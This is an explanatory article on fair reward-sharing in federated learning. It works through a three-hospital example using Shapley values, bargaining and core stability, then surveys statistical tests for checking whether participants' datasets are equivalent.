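# Equal or Contribution-Based Shares in Jointly Trained Models, with Similar and with Different Data

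## Training one model from several parties' data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in 2016, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, which hold typed text and photographs that are useful for training but private. Their method sends the model to the phones and collects only the changes that each phone makes to it.

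Organisations have since taken up the idea. A hospital may see too few cases of a disease to train a good diagnostic model, and privacy law may forbid it to pool its records with other hospitals that have the same problem. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training across huge numbers of devices from training across organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, and lists fraud detection among banks and diagnosis among hospitals as uses. Fair shares are most disputed among organisations, because they may compete with each other and can leave.

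A participant (also called a client, agent, node or player) is a party that trains on its own data and sends updates to the joint training. The joint training produces the shared model. A participant's standalone model is the one it could have trained on its own data alone.

### Federated averaging

A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers to lower the loss, a score for how wrong the model's predictions are. The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed and which Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, still call the default algorithm. It runs in rounds:

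1. A central server sends the current parameters to the participants.
2. Each participant starts from those parameters and trains on its own records, often making several passes through them.
3. Each participant sends its new parameters back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each participant a weight equal to its share of all the training examples. A hospital with 600 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6.
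5. The average becomes the current model, and the next round starts.

The new model is w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k, where w_k is the model that participant k sends back, n_k is that participant's number of examples, and n is the total across all participants.

Averaging several models does not always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. That is why every party receives the same model at the start of each round.

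Erraji and colleagues point out that in this procedure a participant with more data has more weight in the average and also takes more training steps per round, since it has more batches to process. Both effects pull the shared model towards whatever fits that participant's data. This influence is separate from reward, since all participants hold identical parameters when training stops.

Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, call giving everyone the same reward "the egalitarian approach". They think it is unfair to those who contributed most, as Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020) had already argued in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*. Avent and colleagues raise the practical concern that a company may hesitate to join if a competitor can contribute less and get the same model.

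As *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) notes, any participant can receive a copy of the jointly trained model at no additional cost. When two firms split a profit, more for one means less for the other, but giving a small participant a less accurate model does not make the large participant's copy any more accurate. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, accept that giving every member the full value of the group's work would maximise total welfare, but they do not require it because it would leave no room for fairness considerations. The case for unequal shares therefore has to rest on what participants deserve, their incentive to collect data, or rivalry between them, rather than on scarcity.

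### Data of the same kind and data of different kinds

Much of the argument depends on whether the participants' data are alike. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) across participants when every participant's examples are independent draws from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues illustrate this with examples divided among the participants at random, in which case each participant's average loss equals the overall loss in expectation. When this does not hold, the data are non-i.i.d., and one participant's loss can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the whole group's loss.

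*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) models each participant's examples as i.i.d. draws from its local distribution, and the overall distribution as a mixture of the local ones. Data can therefore be i.i.d. within each hospital, for example, but non-i.i.d. across hospitals.

The definition also doesn't depend on how much data each party has. Three hospitals with 5, 50 and 5,000 records from the same patient population have i.i.d. data. McMahan and colleagues treat unequal amounts as a separate property, which they call "unbalanced" data. Avent and colleagues list unequal amounts with differences in distribution, which makes the two easy to confuse.

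The kind of data participants hold can differ in several ways. A model might, for instance, read an input (a scan) and predict a label (tumour or no tumour).

The mix of labels can differ between parties. A cancer centre's scans show tumours far more often than a village clinic's, even if the tumours look the same. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroo photographs, which come from Australia or from zoos.

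The parties' inputs can differ even when the correct label for any given input is the same for all of them. For example, one hospital may have older patients or an older scanner than another. In handwriting recognition, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.

Parties can also label the same data differently. For example, one radiology department may record a small shadow on a scan as suspicious while another records it as normal. Avent and colleagues mention sentiment labels, which vary with person and region.

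They add a fourth kind, in which the same label goes with different inputs (parked cars have snow on them only in some places), and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same four kinds. For fairness, the important distinction is between differences in inputs and differences in labelling practice. If only the inputs differ, a single model can in principle learn the one correct rule, but if two hospitals label identical scans differently, no single model can agree with both.

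### Two ideas of a fair result

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, explain the two main positions with a pair of hospitals, A and B, where A has less data. If A has less because it is small and poor, a fair arrangement might bring the two hospitals' error rates close together. If A has the same resources as B but put less effort into collecting data, a fair arrangement might reward B.

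Egalitarian fairness is the view that participants should get equal or nearly equal results. In Donahue and Kleinberg's definition, no participant's error may exceed λ times any other's, where λ is at least 1 and λ = 1 means exact equality. Contribution-based fairness, which many papers call proportional or collaborative fairness, is the view that rewards should rise with contribution, and *CoRe-Fed* (2026) defines it this way. In Donahue and Kleinberg's exact version, a participant with c times as much data as another should have 1/c times the other's error.

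The choice between equal and contribution-based shares depends mainly on whether parties chose how much data to contribute or were limited by their circumstances. The server can't determine this from the number of records, since a poor hospital and a lazy one could each contribute 5.

Xu and Lyu require only a looser link between contribution and reward. They score a scheme by the correlation between participants' contributions, estimated by the accuracy of their standalone models, and the accuracy of the models they get back. If contributions are 1, 2 and 10, rewards of 2, 3 and 4 score about 0.91, and rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score a perfect 1. But correlation ignores how large the differences in reward are, so rewards of 100.1, 100.2 and 101 would also score 1 despite being nearly equal.

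The terms "proportional fairness" and "group fairness" can be misleading here. "Proportional fairness" is also the name of a bargaining-based objective that *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) brought over from economics and telecommunications. This objective weighs percentage changes in participants' performance and does not reward anyone for contributing. "Group fairness" usually concerns demographic groups, and *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) defines it by sensitive attributes such as age, gender and race. This differs from fairness between hospitals, because a model could have identical error rates at three hospitals and still serve women worse than men at all three.

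Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, stress that the "client" in a paper may be a whole hospital, while the people affected by the model's mistakes are the hospital's patients. The 121 papers they reviewed mostly use hypothetical settings. Of 26 papers on contribution-based fairness, only one ran experiments on data relevant to its intended application.

### Three hospitals and one average

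*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. Three hospitals each want to estimate one average for their own patients, such as how many days a procedure takes off recovery. Individual measurements vary around the true average with variance μe = 10, so a single measurement is typically about three days off. A hospital's standalone model is the average of its own measurements.

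Its error is the expected squared distance between that average and the truth. The sum of n independent measurements has variance 10 · n, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves

error alone = 10 / n.

The error is 2 with 5 measurements, 1 with 10, and 0.4 with 25. Extra data helps a hospital with few measurements much more than one with many. Five more measurements lower the error by 1 for a hospital that starts with 5, and by about 0.07 for one that starts with 25.

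Federated averaging takes a single round when hospitals want the average of their combined measurements. Each hospital sends its own average, and the server weights it by that hospital's number of measurements. The result is exactly the average they would have got by pooling their data.

A second quantity, σ², is the variance of the hospitals' true averages around their common average. It is zero when all three treat the same kind of patient. The formula 10 / n doesn't include σ² because a hospital working alone uses only its own measurements.

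The toy model's reasoning also applies to linear regression with D input variables, since Donahue and Kleinberg show that the regression's error is close to D · μe / n once n is much larger than D. For neural networks, the toy model is an analogy. Donahue and Kleinberg cite work on error curves that follow power laws, which makes the general shape plausible.

### Four things that could be equal

"Equal shares" can refer to at least four different quantities, and a group that equalises one of them will often make another unequal.

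One kind of equality is that every party receives the same model. Federated averaging ensures this by design, and anyone can check it by comparing the parameters. Xu and Lyu mean this equality when they call the method egalitarian.

Participants can also be compared by the error each sees on its own cases. Taik and colleagues report that this is the dominant sense of fair performance in the field. In this sense, one model is fairer than another if its performance varies less between participants. With i.i.d. data, a shared model has the same expected error for every participant, but with non-i.i.d. data it can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore call federated averaging utilitarian, because it minimises the average loss, and keep "egalitarian" for methods that minimise the loss of the worst-off participant. Xu and Lyu call federated averaging egalitarian,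 which is also correct because every participant receives the same model, even if their errors differ.

Participants could instead each gain the same amount over a model trained only on their own data. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) measures the benefit of collaboration against this standalone baseline. Erraji and colleagues use a related quantity, the loss gap, which is a participant's loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss reachable on its own data.

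The last quantity is the reward per unit contributed. The unit might be a measurement or a point of standalone accuracy, and the reward might be money or, in some schemes, a model whose quality depends on the party's contribution.

Numbers show how far apart these can lie. Take two of the hospitals, one with 25 measurements and one with 5, that treat the same kind of patient, and suppose that joint training lowers the large one's error from 0.4 to 0.3. What the small one should get depends on what the group wants to equalise:

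| Arrangement | Error, hospital with 25 | Error, hospital with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.4 | 2 |
| Same model, so same error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same reward per measurement (error × n) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Same gain over the standalone model | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The large hospital's error is 0.3 in every joint arrangement. The small hospital improves by 1.7, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the arrangement. A smaller improvement for the small hospital doesn't make the large one's model more accurate, though it may give the large hospital an advantage over a rival.

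In the first row, where each hospital works alone, error times n is 10 for both. Donahue and Kleinberg observe that exact proportionality always holds when nobody shares anything, so proportionality to contribution can't be the only test of a good arrangement. A group also needs individual rationality, a game theory term meaning that no participant does worse in the group than with its standalone model. All three joint arrangements in the table meet this condition, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

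## Why equal shares are fair when the datasets are equivalent

When the hospitals hold statistically equivalent data, the joint arrangements that gave the small hospital such different errors all give the same result. Datasets are statistically equivalent when they come from the same distribution and have the same size, quality and collection cost, so swapping two participants changes nothing in expectation.

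Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each have 20 measurements from the same patient population. Alone, each has an expected error of 10/20 = 0.5. Together they have 60 measurements, and the average of all 60 has an expected error of 10/60, or about 0.167. If every hospital gets this average, they all have the same model, the same reduction in expected error compared with working alone (0.333) and the same reduction per measurement contributed (0.333/20, or about 0.017).

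The three hospitals' equal errors satisfy both egalitarian and contribution-based fairness. Donahue and Kleinberg's λ is exactly 1 because the errors are equal, and exact proportionality also requires equal errors because the hospitals have the same amount of data.

Xu and Lyu score fairness with a correlation that is undefined when all contributions are identical, so in that case they reward everyone equally. Their argument against equal rewards uses the example of clinical trial data, which takes a lot of time and money to collect. They argue that sharing the result equally is unfair to the researchers who spent the most, but this doesn't apply if A, B and C all spent the same.

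### Measuring contribution with the Shapley value

The example of three hospitals and one average is simple enough to settle by inspection. Cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they produce together, offers a more general argument. The argument starts from a value function v(S), which is how much a group S of participants would achieve without the others.

Suppose a hospital with no data at all would have to guess, with an expected squared error of 2. The value of a group is then how far its data brings the error below 2:

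v(S) = 2 − 10 / N_S, with v = 0 for the empty group,

where N_S is the group's total number of measurements.

| Group | Measurements | Error | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One hospital | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two hospitals | 40 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| All three | 60 | 0.167 | 1.833 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a value in 1953, and he later described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967). The participants line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each one gets credit for what it adds to the group ahead of it. A participant's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

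The first hospital in any order adds 1.5, the second adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.083. Each hospital is in each position in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is (1.5 + 0.25 + 0.083) / 3 = 0.611.

The general formula for participant i in a group of n is

φ_i = Σ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every group S that contains i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which i arrives right after the other members of S. With three hospitals it is 1/3 for i alone, 1/6 for each of the two pairs that include i, and 1/3 for the full group, which gives 0.611 again.

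Shapley arrived at this formula from a short list of conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two participants that contribute the same to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a participant that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a participant's share of two projects taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

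Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. Serrano thinks additivity has the least to do with fairness and is mainly a mathematical convenience. Young showed in 1985 that additivity isn't needed, because efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a participant's share depends only on its own marginal contributions lead to the same formula.

The figure of 0.611 is each hospital's share of the credit for producing one model. It matters if the group has a single thing to divide, such as a licence fee from an outside clinic. Shapley assumed that members can pass value to each other as money, but anyone can copy a model, so every hospital can use the shared model and have an error 1.833 below the guess. A hospital working alone already has v = 1.5, so none would join in order to get 0.611.

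Serrano points out that efficiency in this sense amounts to economic efficiency only in games where two separate groups never lose total value by merging. This example does not meet that condition. Two hospitals have a total value of 3 when they work separately and 1.75 as a pair, because v counts their joint model only once.

### Why symmetry is enough

Equal shares don't depend on Shapley's formula. The entry by Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, states symmetry in terms of relabelling: if the participants exchange names and the value function changes to match, the shares move with the names. The proof takes three steps:

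1. Replacing A with B in any group leaves the group's value unchanged, because v depends only on the number of measurements and both hospitals bring 20.
2. If A and B exchange names, every group therefore has the same value as before, and the value function is the same function.
3. By symmetry, B's share after the exchange equals A's share before it. Since the value function hasn't changed, B's share hasn't changed either, so the two shares are equal.

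The same steps work for B and C. Nothing in the proof refers to averages, hospitals or the number 10, so it covers any model and any number of interchangeable participants. It also covers any symmetric rule that gives a single answer.

Symmetry makes the shares equal but doesn't determine their size. Three shares of zero would be symmetric, and so would giving everyone an equally bad model. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total value of 1.833, so each share is 1.833/3.

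Without symmetry, the other three axioms don't determine how to divide the total. Suppose the group always credits each hospital with what it added when it joined, with A first, then B, then C. The shares are 1.5, 0.25 and 0.083, which add up to 1.833. A hospital that added nothing would get nothing, and the rule is additive, but three identical hospitals get very different amounts. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, mentions a family of rules, the weighted Shapley values, that keep marginal contributions and drop symmetry.

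Hospital A might feel that it deserves more for joining first. If A did extra work to start the project, the hospitals weren't equivalent. If A merely signed first, it is claiming a larger share for something that made no difference to the model.

Symmetry also depends on what participants add, which can be different from what they own. Serrano gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which 51 votes pass a law. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have a single seat each. Any two of the three largest parties together have a majority, and the single-seat parties never change the result. The party with 5 seats therefore gets a third of the value, the same as each party with 46.

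### Bargaining and the worst-off hospital

Someone who rejects the Shapley value can arrive at equal shares in other ways. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution for two parties both from axioms and from a model of how they negotiate. The Nash bargaining solution, in the form that extends to larger groups, is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal.

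The three hospitals gain 0.333 each, or 1.0 in total. If they can convert accuracy into money, they can divide the 1.0 however they like, and the product of their gains is largest when each gets a third. That product is about 0.037, compared with 0.031 for a split of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Without money, each hospital can gain anywhere from nothing to 0.333, depending on how good a model it gets, and the product is largest when all three get the full model.

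The Nash product does not account for what any two hospitals could do without the third. That can matter in groups of three or more, but not when every pair is the same. Hart notes that, for two participants, the generalisations of the Shapley value to cases without money usually coincide with Nash's solution.

The maximin rule picks the arrangement in which the worst-off participant does as well as possible. If three hospitals divide a total of 1.0 and one gets more than a third, another must get less than a third, so only equal shares satisfy the rule.

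Maximising the total gain doesn't settle the division, because when money can change hands, every division of 1.0 has the same total.

### Stability leaves room for unequal shares

A hospital with a bad deal could leave, so self-interest may seem to protect identical hospitals from unequal treatment. Game theorists study the option to leave with the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving and working on its own.

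To apply it here, let the value of a group be its members' total reduction in error compared with working alone. One hospital has a value of 0. Two hospitals each lower their error from 0.5 to 0.25, so their value is 0.5. Three hospitals have a value of 1.0.

Suppose A gets 0.5 and B and C get 0.25 each. All three use the shared model, and B and C each pay A an amount worth 0.083. No hospital would do better alone. B and C together get 0.5, and each of the other pairs gets 0.75. No pair can produce more than 0.5 by leaving, so this division is stable even though all three hospitals contributed equally.

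Worse divisions are stable too. A and B could take 0.5 each and leave C with nothing. C can't offer either of them more to form a pair, because a pair produces only 0.5 in total and A and B each get that much already. Serrano remarks that the core can contain divisions that treat players very differently, and here it contains every division of 1.0 in which each hospital gets between 0 and 0.5. The set is symmetric, since swapping the hospitals' shares in any of these divisions gives another division in the core, but the individual divisions needn't be equal.

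Stability can also rule out equal shares. In Serrano's example, any two of three players can claim the full value of 1, so two players could leave an equal split and get half each instead of a third. No other division is stable either. For the hospitals, equal shares are stable. Among k hospitals with 20 measurements each, the gain per hospital is 0.5 · (1 − 1/k), which rises with k, so no subgroup can gain by leaving an equal split among the full group.

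The Shapley value of this second game gives each hospital a third. Every hospital already gains that much from using the shared model, so no money needs to change hands. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, prove more generally that payments vanish between identical participants that contribute equally. Crediting hospitals in the order they joined would now give A nothing and B and C 0.5 each. The same rule gave A by far the most when v measured accuracy, so which hospital it favours depends on how the group defines value, while the Shapley value gives equal shares under both definitions.

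### Lucky and unlucky samples

The obvious objection is that the datasets are equivalent only in expectation, so each hospital's average still depends on which patients it happened to see. Suppose the treatment's true effect is to shorten recovery by 4 days, and the hospitals' own averages are 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7. The shared average is then 4.6.

| Hospital | Own average | Squared error alone | Squared error with shared model | Gain |
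|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| C | 4.7 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The three hospitals' errors when working alone average 0.5, as the formula predicts, but A drew a lucky sample and would have done better by itself. If measurements follow a normal distribution, a given hospital's own average is closer to the truth than the shared one about 30% of the time with three hospitals and about 19% with ten. Individual rationality, which holds for expected errors, can therefore fail for actual ones.

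Hospital A could argue that it deserves more than B because its data turned out to be better. One reply is to judge fairness ex ante, before anyone knows the results. At that point, each hospital expected an error of 0.5 alone and 0.167 in the group, and accepted the same risk of regretting the decision. Someone who buys fire insurance and has no fire can't fairly ask for the premium back. Hart likewise reads the Shapley value as "an a priori evaluation" of a player's expected payoffs, and compares it to valuing a lottery before the draw.

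Ex ante equality, meaning equal prospects beforehand, is a weak standard by itself, because a lottery that gave one hospital the entire gain could also meet it. But the shared model also does well ex post, meaning after the results are in, because all three hospitals have the same error of 0.36. Their gains differ only because they would have had different luck training alone.

The other reply is that A's sample was better, but the group can't tell from the three estimates. The hospitals see 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7, and don't know that the truth is 4. If they scored each hospital by its distance from the shared average, C would come first and A last. A test set large enough to reveal the truth would solve this, but the group could simply use that extra data to estimate the average. For more complicated models, Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing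 Federated Learning* that Shapley scoring often relies on a public test set, which many groups don't have.

Their alternative rewards a site more when its changes to the model's parameters go in the same direction as another site's more often than they would by chance. They used this on a production line where cameras check circuit boards for missing components, with five sites and 672 images. One site with low-quality data got a smaller reward, and the other four got similar ones. Luck probably matters less here than in a comparison of three averages, because a network has thousands of parameters, but one small deployment is weak evidence.

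Even if the score were perfect, giving A a bonus for luck wouldn't encourage better data collection, because A can't plan to be lucky again. If A could tell in advance that its data would be better, for example because it has newer equipment, then the datasets differed in quality and weren't equivalent. If the same hospitals work together on many estimates, each will sometimes be lucky.

### What the argument assumes

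The conclusion uses five conditions.

| Condition | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | The hospitals' true averages are identical (σ² = 0) | The shared average can suit one hospital better than another |
| Same size | 20 measurements each | One hospital adds more than another to the groups it joins |
| Same quality | Measurements vary with variance 10 everywhere | With variance 20, a hospital's 20 measurements are worth only 10 of the others' |
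| Same cost | Each hospital paid the same for its data | One hospital gave up more to make the same contribution |
| Same use | A given drop in error is worth the same to each | One hospital benefits more from an identical model |

The value function reflects differences in distribution, size and quality, so symmetry accounts for them. The proof does not strictly require datasets to match in all three. For example, a hospital with 40 measurements of variance 20 contributes as much as one with 20 measurements of variance 10, provided the server gives the noisier measurements less weight. The two hospitals are interchangeable even though their datasets differ in size and quality.

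The value function v doesn't include cost or use. If C had paid twice as much as A for its 20 measurements, the Shapley value would still be 0.611 for both, and C could reasonably object. If C treated ten times as many patients as A, the same model would do about ten times as much good at C. Equal use also matters among competitors, because when three rival hospitals improve by the same amount, none gains an advantage over the others.

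Equal shares must also be conditional on equal contributions. A 21st measurement would lower the error of a hospital working alone by about 0.024. In the group it would be the 61st, and would lower the error by about 0.003, roughly a ninth as much. If the group promised everyone the full model regardless of what they contributed, each hospital would have a reason to collect less, and the datasets might soon stop being equivalent. Alkarmi and colleagues cite earlier work in which almost nobody contributes data when access to the joint model is unconditional. The hospitals should therefore agree that each gets an equal share in return for 20 comparable measurements, and they need a way to check that everyone has them.

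## How to check whether the datasets are equivalent

Hospitals A, B and C can't look at each other's records, so they have to compare facts about their data. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. They can reveal differences between the datasets but can't prove that there are none.

### Sizes, collection methods and costs

The group can start with a questionnaire in which each hospital reports how many measurements it has, which patients it included, what equipment it used and what the work cost. Costs have to come from the questionnaire because the records don't show them. The hospitals should count patients as well as measurements, since two measurements from each of ten patients carry less information than one from each of 20 patients.

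The answers reveal little. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen, 2025) treats the size and format of a hospital's data as things other hospitals may already know. Rival companies might be more secretive, especially about costs.

But a participant can easily lie about the size of its dataset. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) notes that schemes based on self-reported data assume that participants are honest and able to judge their own situation. A false size also harms the model, because federated averaging uses the reported sizes as weights. If A has 20 measurements and claims 60, its weight rises from a third to 0.6, and the expected error of the shared average rises from 0.167 to 0.22. A gets the worse average too, so it benefits from lying only if rewards depend on reported size.

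### Label counts and outcomes

For a model that looks for tumours, the hospitals can compare how many of their scans have each label. The usual method is the chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if all hospitals had the same mix. If one hospital has 50 tumours in 200 scans and another has 30 in 200, two hospitals with the same mix would differ at least this much only about 1% of the time. With 5 in 20 and 3 in 20, the percentages are the same, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 43% of the time.

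A difference in counts could mean that one hospital has sicker patients or stricter radiologists. Two hospitals with equal counts could still disagree about individual scans.

Counts can be sensitive when a disease is rare. *FED-χ²* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) has each site encode its counts in a short vector, and the server sees only the sum of the vectors. The method is reportedly almost as accurate as a test on pooled data. However, the server cannot inspect each site's counts to check whether they are false.

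When the outcome is a number, such as days of recovery, each hospital can share its average and variance. If a few extreme patients could distort the averages, a rank test is safer. It checks how often a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, which should be about half the time if the groups are the same. Keeping the data apart changes the test's result very little. In simulations with two groups of people spread over three centres, *Federated Statistical Analysis* (2023) reports a median p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups were the same) of 0.0480 without pooling and 0.0474 with it.

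### Telling two hospitals' records apart

A scan consists of thousands of numbers, so comparing averages isn't enough. A test of whether two samples come from the same distribution is called a two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a version in which a classifier tries to guess where each record came from:

1. Mark A's records with 0 and B's with 1, using the same number from each.
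2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% it would get by guessing.

If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy on n test records varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 100 records this is 5 percentage points, so an accuracy above 58% would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

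The chance of noticing a real difference is called the test's power. It is approximately

power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 0.5, z is 1.645 for a one-in-twenty threshold, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time, the power is 22% with 20 test records, 64% with 100 and 99% with 400.

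Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a small neural network could tell apart sets of papers from a machine learning conference. With 138 to 394 test papers, it distinguished papers on different subjects, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, in every trial. It wrongly found a difference between two samples of Bayesian papers in only 0.2% of trials.

The test needs a fair amount of data because records used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore describes it as unsuitable for small datasets. The test can also pick up harmless differences, such as a hospital name that the scanner prints in the corner of each image. Checking which features the classifier relies on can help spot such differences, but it also shows everyone what is distinctive about a hospital's patients.

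A classifier trained only on inputs can't detect differences in labelling, so each record should include the label. Even then, a simple classifier can miss these differences. If A and B have identical scans and equally many tumour labels, but attach the labels to different scans, a linear classifier can do no better than guessing, because it gives the scan and the label separate weights. The group then needs a model that can combine the two. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes tests that directly compare the relation between inputs and labels. Its classifier-based version must also estimate how much more common each input is at one site than at the other, which uses more data.

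Fuentes and colleagues avoid putting both hospitals' records in one place by training the classifier on encrypted data. The hospitals decrypt only the final similarity score. In records from 12 American hospitals, with 3,000 intensive-care patients each, the scores computed on encrypted data had a correlation of over 90% with those computed on unencrypted data. When each hospital added data from the one partner this method picked, ten of the 12 got better at predicting deaths. This suggests that the score measures similarity that matters for the model.

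They rank the alternatives by how much information each one leaks. Sharing raw samples is the riskiest, although some contracts require sharing 1% of the data before negotiations start, which here would be 30 patients. Sharing summary statistics is less risky, and their own method reveals nothing beyond what they assume is public. Another option is to add random noise to the results so that nobody can learn much about any one patient, as *Federated and differentially private estimation of KL divergence* (2024) does when it estimates how similar datasets are. But noise makes small differences even harder to see.

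Encryption doesn't stop a hospital from submitting altered records. Fuentes and colleagues assume that nobody does this, but acknowledge the assumption is harder to defend in larger groups and more competitive industries.

### Testing every model at every hospital

Another approach is to compare the models trained on each dataset instead of the datasets themselves. Each hospital trains a model on only its own data, then tests every hospital's model on records it kept out of training.

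In the running example, a model's test error is the average squared distance between its estimate and new patients' measurements. The expected test error is 10 because patients vary, plus 0.5 because the estimate is imprecise, plus the squared difference between the two hospitals' true averages. Suppose C's patients recover two days faster than those at A and B:

| Model trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
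|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| B | 10.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| C | 14.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

Errors should be compared within a column, because they come from the same patients. C's model is best at C and worst elsewhere, which means that C's data differ in kind, not just in quality. If C's patients were like the others but its measurements were noisier, with variance 20, every model would have an error about 10 higher at C, and C's model would be slightly worse everywhere.

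Researchers already make tables of how medical models perform across sites. *FedScore* (2023) tested ten sites' local models at all ten sites and gave a confidence interval for each result. The intervals matter because a few of the 100 results will stand out by chance. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compares how models from three institutions perform where they were trained and at the other institutions.

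With simple averages, the table adds nothing to a direct comparison, because the gap between two models at a hospital depends only on the average of that hospital's test patients. The table is more useful for neural networks, whose parameters are hard to compare. Differences such as the scanner's printed name don't affect the table if they don't affect the models' predictions.

For these tests, each hospital has to give its standalone model to the others, who may be competitors, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. The hospital that runs a test also reports the result, so it could understate the scores of its rivals' models. Its own column would then look like that of a hospital whose patients really differ.

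### Comparing updates

In federated averaging, each hospital already sends its model updates to the server, so the server can compare them without collecting more data. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested how well contribution scores pick out bad data. Five participants had image data from the same distribution, and the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their labels, respectively, with random ones. Scores based on the cosine similarity of each participant's update to the combined update were 0.215, 0.213, 0.206, 0.193 and 0.173, which correctly ranks the participants from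 the cleanest data to the most corrupted. The scores varied by about 0.001 over ten repeats. The ranking no longer held when the server used Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others.

The direction of the updates can mislead, as the running example shows. If the shared model starts at 0 and the hospitals' averages are 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7, all three updates point up, and they would do so even if the patients were quite different. Once the shared model reaches 4.6, A's update points down and the other two point up, although the hospitals differ only by chance. Direction is more informative in a network with thousands of parameters, but there too the updates agree most while the model is learning the basics.

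Size also affects the score, because a large participant has more weight in the combined update. In another experiment by Pejo and colleagues, the participant with 51% of the data scored 0.556 and the one with 6% scored 0.054. They also describe an earlier attack, called ACE, in which a participant gets a high score without good data by predicting the next shared model and sending an update that matches it.

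### How small a difference the hospitals can detect

An average of 20 measurements has a variance of 0.5, so the difference between two hospitals' averages has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a standard error of 1 day. The usual test reports a difference when the gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that gives a false positive 5% of the time when the true averages are equal.

| True difference (days) | Chance of noticing, 20 measurements each | Chance of noticing, 160 each |
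|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% (false alarm) | 5% (false alarm) |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 1 | 17% | 81% |
| 2 | 52% | over 99% |
| 3 | 85% | over 99% |

With 20 measurements each, the hospitals would usually fail to detect a true difference of less than about 2 days, and an undetected difference can still make the shared model worse for one hospital than its own model. The earlier averages of 4.1, 5.0 and 4.7 differ by at most 0.9, which is less than one standard error.

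Testing more pairs also leads to more false alarms. Three identical hospitals form three pairs, and the chance that at least one looks different is about 12%. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, and a false alarm is more likely than not. A stricter threshold prevents this but makes real differences even easier to miss.

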